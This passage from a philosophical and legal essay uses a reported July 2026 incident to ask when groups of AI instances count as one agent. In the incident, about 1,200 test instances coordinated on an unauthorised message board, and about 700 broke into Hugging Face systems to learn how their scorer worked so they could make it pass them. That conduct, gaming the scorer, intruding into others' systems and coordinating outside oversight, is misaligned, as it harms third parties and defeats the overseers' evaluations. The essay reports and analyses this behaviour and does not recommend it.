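In July 2026, AI instances that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each instance to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked together. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls each of them an agent. This report uses "instance" to leave open whether they also formed a larger agent.

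Many of the instances had tasks that could not be solved as intended, so they looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

For a universalist, the 1,200 have a fusion, and so do the 700. The 700 and the Hugging Face servers they attacked also have a fusion together, but nobody would hold that object responsible for the break-in. We can't infer anything about responsibility from the existence of a fusion, so we have to look at what the instances did and how they were organised.

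The 1,200 instances go some way towards meeting List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. The board held findings that any of them could use, and they corrected each other's mistakes. When their machines began to reset without warning, one instance blamed a memory shortage, but others reported resets without any shortage, and the theory lost support. The instances also shared a false belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, which OpenAI had not set it up to do, and this belief explains days of joint work. Projects also outlasted the instances that began them. The instance that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget, and the newcomer gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 instances, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through others.

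But the 1,200 instances had no way to settle a question for the whole group. They were not all there at the same time, since only 533 had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, with mixed results. One instance gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. METR also suggests that they may have understood each other's cryptic messages because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some of what looks like organisation may therefore result from their similarity.

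The twins test is whether each instance was satisfied when another succeeded. Some instances risked their own tasks on experiments to gather information for the rest, which suggests a shared goal. However, the recruiters for these experiments looked for instances with little budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. The instance that first proposed one series of experiments dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high. An instance with its own goal and some goodwill towards the others would behave the same way, so it is not clear that the instances count as one agent under this test.

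The 700 had a common target and divided the work into what they called lanes, so they may look like a better candidate. But METR's researchers picked them out by what they did, and a group picked out that way need not form an agent. People who run for shelter when it starts to rain all want the same thing, for example, but they need not form an agent. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 instances that joined in the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. They include a wish for information about the scorer in 97 cases, an assignment from another instance in 25 and a wish to help the others in 21. Defining the group by participation also leaves out an instance that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed away, though it might still belong to the group, just as an employee who refuses to carry out a company's plan is still an employee.

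An AI classifier identified eleven instances as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack then faded. But a large share of the other instances stopped at about the same time, so the timing is not good evidence that the eleven had been directing the attack. METR describes coordinators who each gave work to others, not eleven instances making decisions together. Its account supports calling them coordinators, but gives little reason to call the eleven together an agent.

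The best candidate is a much smaller group than the 1,200, which are at most a borderline case. One team kept a shared file that only one member, B, was allowed to change. When the file disappeared and B did not answer, another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D found a precedent in which a teammate had waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. B later came back, thanked D and agreed not to make changes itself. The team had a goal, a rule, a way to make exceptions and a way to hand over a job, so it is reasonable to call it a functional agent while this lasted.

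Even these verdicts are tentative. METR's researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the events. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. METR's account also covers a single uncontrolled episode, so we can't use it to determine whether a one-agent model would have predicted what the 1,200 did under different rewards. We also can't determine from the messages whether anything had experiences.

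### An authority that need not be an agent

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, interprets METR's findings by distinguishing the message board, which only stores messages, from "the Board", a social entity that the instances created by using it. He calls the Board *self-transcendent*, meaning that the instances produced its rules and expectations and then treated them as external constraints. He does not claim that the 1,200 were an agent.

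The use of mailboxes shows how this can happen. According to METR, one instance set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another instance apparently had the same idea independently. This time others started using the mailbox, and a further instance called it a "new convention" and copied it. No instance had the job of designing a messaging system, but later instances found one already in use.

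Grinbaum gives four reasons for treating the Board as a higher-level entity: nobody designed it, it persisted while its members came and went, it contained different roles, and its demands affected what instances did. He also points out that it had no clear boundary and no unified procedure for making decisions, and concludes that it had "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

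Grinbaum's four features are not enough for agency, because the rules of everyday politeness have them too: nobody designed them, they persist, they assign different roles to hosts and guests, and they affect what people do. One instance in the July case wrote, "We should obey collective," but people can also obey a custom without anybody having given an order. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, and treats such remarks as records of the reasons instances gave, which may not be what caused them to act. A classification should therefore list "has authority over its members" separately from "is an agent".

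Grinbaum also denies that the Board's authority makes it a responsible person, partly because no institution exists through which anyone could hold it responsible. Fourie describes Peter French's stricter standard, on which a company is an agent because it has an internal decision structure, meaning an organisation chart and a set of rules that turn individuals' decisions into the company's. The 1,200 had roles and some rules, but nothing that turned the decisions of all of them into decisions of the group.

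Grinbaum takes his paper's title from an ancient story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. He uses the story to illustrate the habit of retelling a gradual process as a single founding act. Within days of METR's report, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Such stories are easier to follow than 70,000 messages, but they describe a single agent before anyone has shown that there was one.

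### Which human, and which agent

Lawyers have their own reasons to classify AI systems. In the home-network story, two FBI agents knock on the door three months after the assistant improves the connection. The logs show that an unclaimed instance approved the route through the defence contractor's network. Some of the other instances no longer exist, and the remaining systems all report that they followed their instructions.

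Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identity problems. *Thin* identity means connecting each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick* identity means telling AI agents apart by finding stable units with coherent goals. In the July case, thin identity is easy to establish, at least to the level of a company, because OpenAI was running all 1,200 instances. The difficulty discussed above concerns thick identity.

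Arbel and colleagues use a comparison to argue that courts should not settle for thin identity. If a Walmart employee murders several people, Walmart may be liable for careless hiring, but it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee, who knew of the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them. They say that AI systems will similarly make decisions that no human could have foreseen or supervised, and that penalizing the systems themselves could influence those decisions.

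Such a penalty has to fall on the right unit, but courts sometimes have to act without knowing which unit that is. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father. Neither admitted paternity, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The ruling provided for the child without establishing who the father was. A rule that made all eighteen instances in the home-network story pay could likewise compensate a victim without settling how many agents there were.

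### The algorithmic corporation

To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to register their names. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key to sign for the company, and could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other instances. In the home-network story, one copy's token might let it inspect the network settings but not change them, while another's might let it spend up to $100. A bank would check the token and would not need to know whether the instance presenting it was the same agent as the day before.

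The law would treat everything done with a company's key or tokens as the company's act, which would connect it to an owner. This solves the thin problem by stipulation, without identifying any agents. Arbel and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody would have to count the agents.

The A-corp proposal makes a legal status precise. It is not a precisification of "agent" in the functional sense, because it can get even the clear cases wrong. If the ten unrelated instances all held tokens from one A-corp, they would form one legal person but clearly not one functional agent. If half of a closely coordinated team worked for one A-corp and half for another, there would be two legal persons and perhaps one agent.

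For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. AI agents need money and computing power, whatever their goals are. A manager that shares its key with an instance that has different goals may lose the company's assets to it, so managers will be careful about which instances they trust. Companies with careless managers will eventually run out of money. A-corps don't exist yet, but Arbel and colleagues predict that those that survive will mostly have coherent goals and will obey the law to protect their assets. The law would not have to decide whether the fusion in case 55 is an agent, because such cases would become rarer.

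One difficulty is that a break-in doesn't require a valid signature as a contract does, so instances that want to do something illegal have good reason not to use their key. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the law may eventually have to require an A-corp for any capable AI agent. Unregistered agents would then be illegal, but somebody would still have to find out who was running them.

The July case also shows that a signature is little evidence of the signer's goals. After one instance accidentally impersonated another, some instances began signing their messages. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a key, but not whether the holder wanted the same thing as the reader. One instance seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

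The problem with the twins recurs if two A-corps share a goal and each is content for either of them to achieve it. One can take the blame and go bankrupt while the other carries on. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal works whether or not AI agents care about their copies, as long as those copies are in the same A-corp. But copies of one model will presumably work for many different owners. If they all share a goal, the boundaries between companies will not match the boundaries between agents.

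Competition might also select for profitability rather than harmlessness. A company goes under when it loses money, so one that harms others without being caught may do as well as one that harms nobody. And if the incentives work as intended, they will make loose collections of instances into well-coordinated groups with their own assets. Such groups would be easier to deter but might also be better at resisting control.

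### When two systems count as the same

The EU's AI Act raises a different question of identity. Somebody has to check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before a provider can sell it, and check again after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the modification rule amounts to a test of whether a system is still the same one. He also argues that, for stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems are the same at a single time.

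Ferrario proposes identity criteria for AI systems by adapting a theory of artefacts called *function+*. He describes a system by what it is for, by its "trustworthiness profile" (the commitments it has to keep, such as accuracy and fairness) and by its "trustworthiness level" (a measure of how well it keeps them). Two systems are the same at a given time if all three match, and a system remains the same over time if none of the three changes.

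Ferrario applies this test to software that sorts emergency patients in a hospital. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The provider says it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. By the test, the clinicians are right unless the original documents allowed for such changes. He also imagines two border-control systems that use the same models and are equally accurate, though one is faster and costs more. If both systems' commitments include speed, they are the same system only when their overall levels match.

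The two border-control systems are at different airports, so they are two objects regardless of the test's result. They can still be the same in the way that two copies of a novel are the same book. A regulator can use the test to decide when evidence about one system applies to another, but not to count the agents in either. A swarm that replaces its members every hour could count as the same system under the test all day, as its owner would expect. Conversely, if isolated instances start to exchange messages, the whole may no longer keep its commitments even though nobody has altered any instance. A regulator who tested each instance separately would miss this change.

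Trustworthiness comes in degrees, so requiring levels to match exactly would make almost every update produce a new system. Some tolerance seems necessary, but it leads to another sorites series. Suppose a system starts with a level of 0.95, each update lowers it by 0.01, and the regulator tolerates a difference of 0.02. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, the system can keep getting worse without ever counting as a new one. It is safer to compare each version with the one that passed the original check, because the third update, to 0.92, then exceeds the tolerance and produces a new system.

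### Whether a chosen threshold makes the question idle

If someone has to choose the threshold for "agent", asking whether a group is an agent may seem pointless. We could report how much the instances coordinate without using the word.

Many useful distinctions depend on chosen thresholds, however. The voting age of eighteen is chosen, but it matters a great deal whether somebody may vote. A threshold's purpose can also limit where it should be set. Suppose that inspecting an AI system costs $1,000 and would prevent $10,000 of damage if its instances were about to cause harm together. An inspection is then worth its cost when the chance of such harm is above 10%. If groups with a certain level of coordination usually have a 10% chance of causing such harm, that level is a sensible threshold for inspections. It would be a poor threshold for penalties, since nine out of ten of the groups just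 above it would do no harm.

A regulator who tracked only coordination would know how closely instances worked together but not what they were trying to do. A team that repairs software and a team that attacks it might score the same. Knowing a group's goals and how well it pursues them helps to predict how it will respond when someone tries to stop it. Blocking the usual route may be enough to stop a group that is only a crowd with similar habits, but an agent will probably look for another route, and another member may take over when its coordinator stops. These predictions are the main reason to keep the word "agent", and a regulator should use it only where there is evidence for them.

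Requiring a yes-or-no answer can also leave out useful information. Three hours after the first message on the main board in the July case, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. Someone who had to say at that point whether they were a group agent would probably, and reasonably, have said no. But the attack was two days away, and it would have been useful to know how quickly the instances were finding each other.

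Companies can also game a single published threshold. If groups need a licence once half of their decisions pass through a joint plan, a company can keep its groups at 49%, or split one plan into two that match. A regulator can make this harder by recording each group's percentage as well as whether it needs a licence, because a cluster of groups just below the threshold is a reason to investigate.
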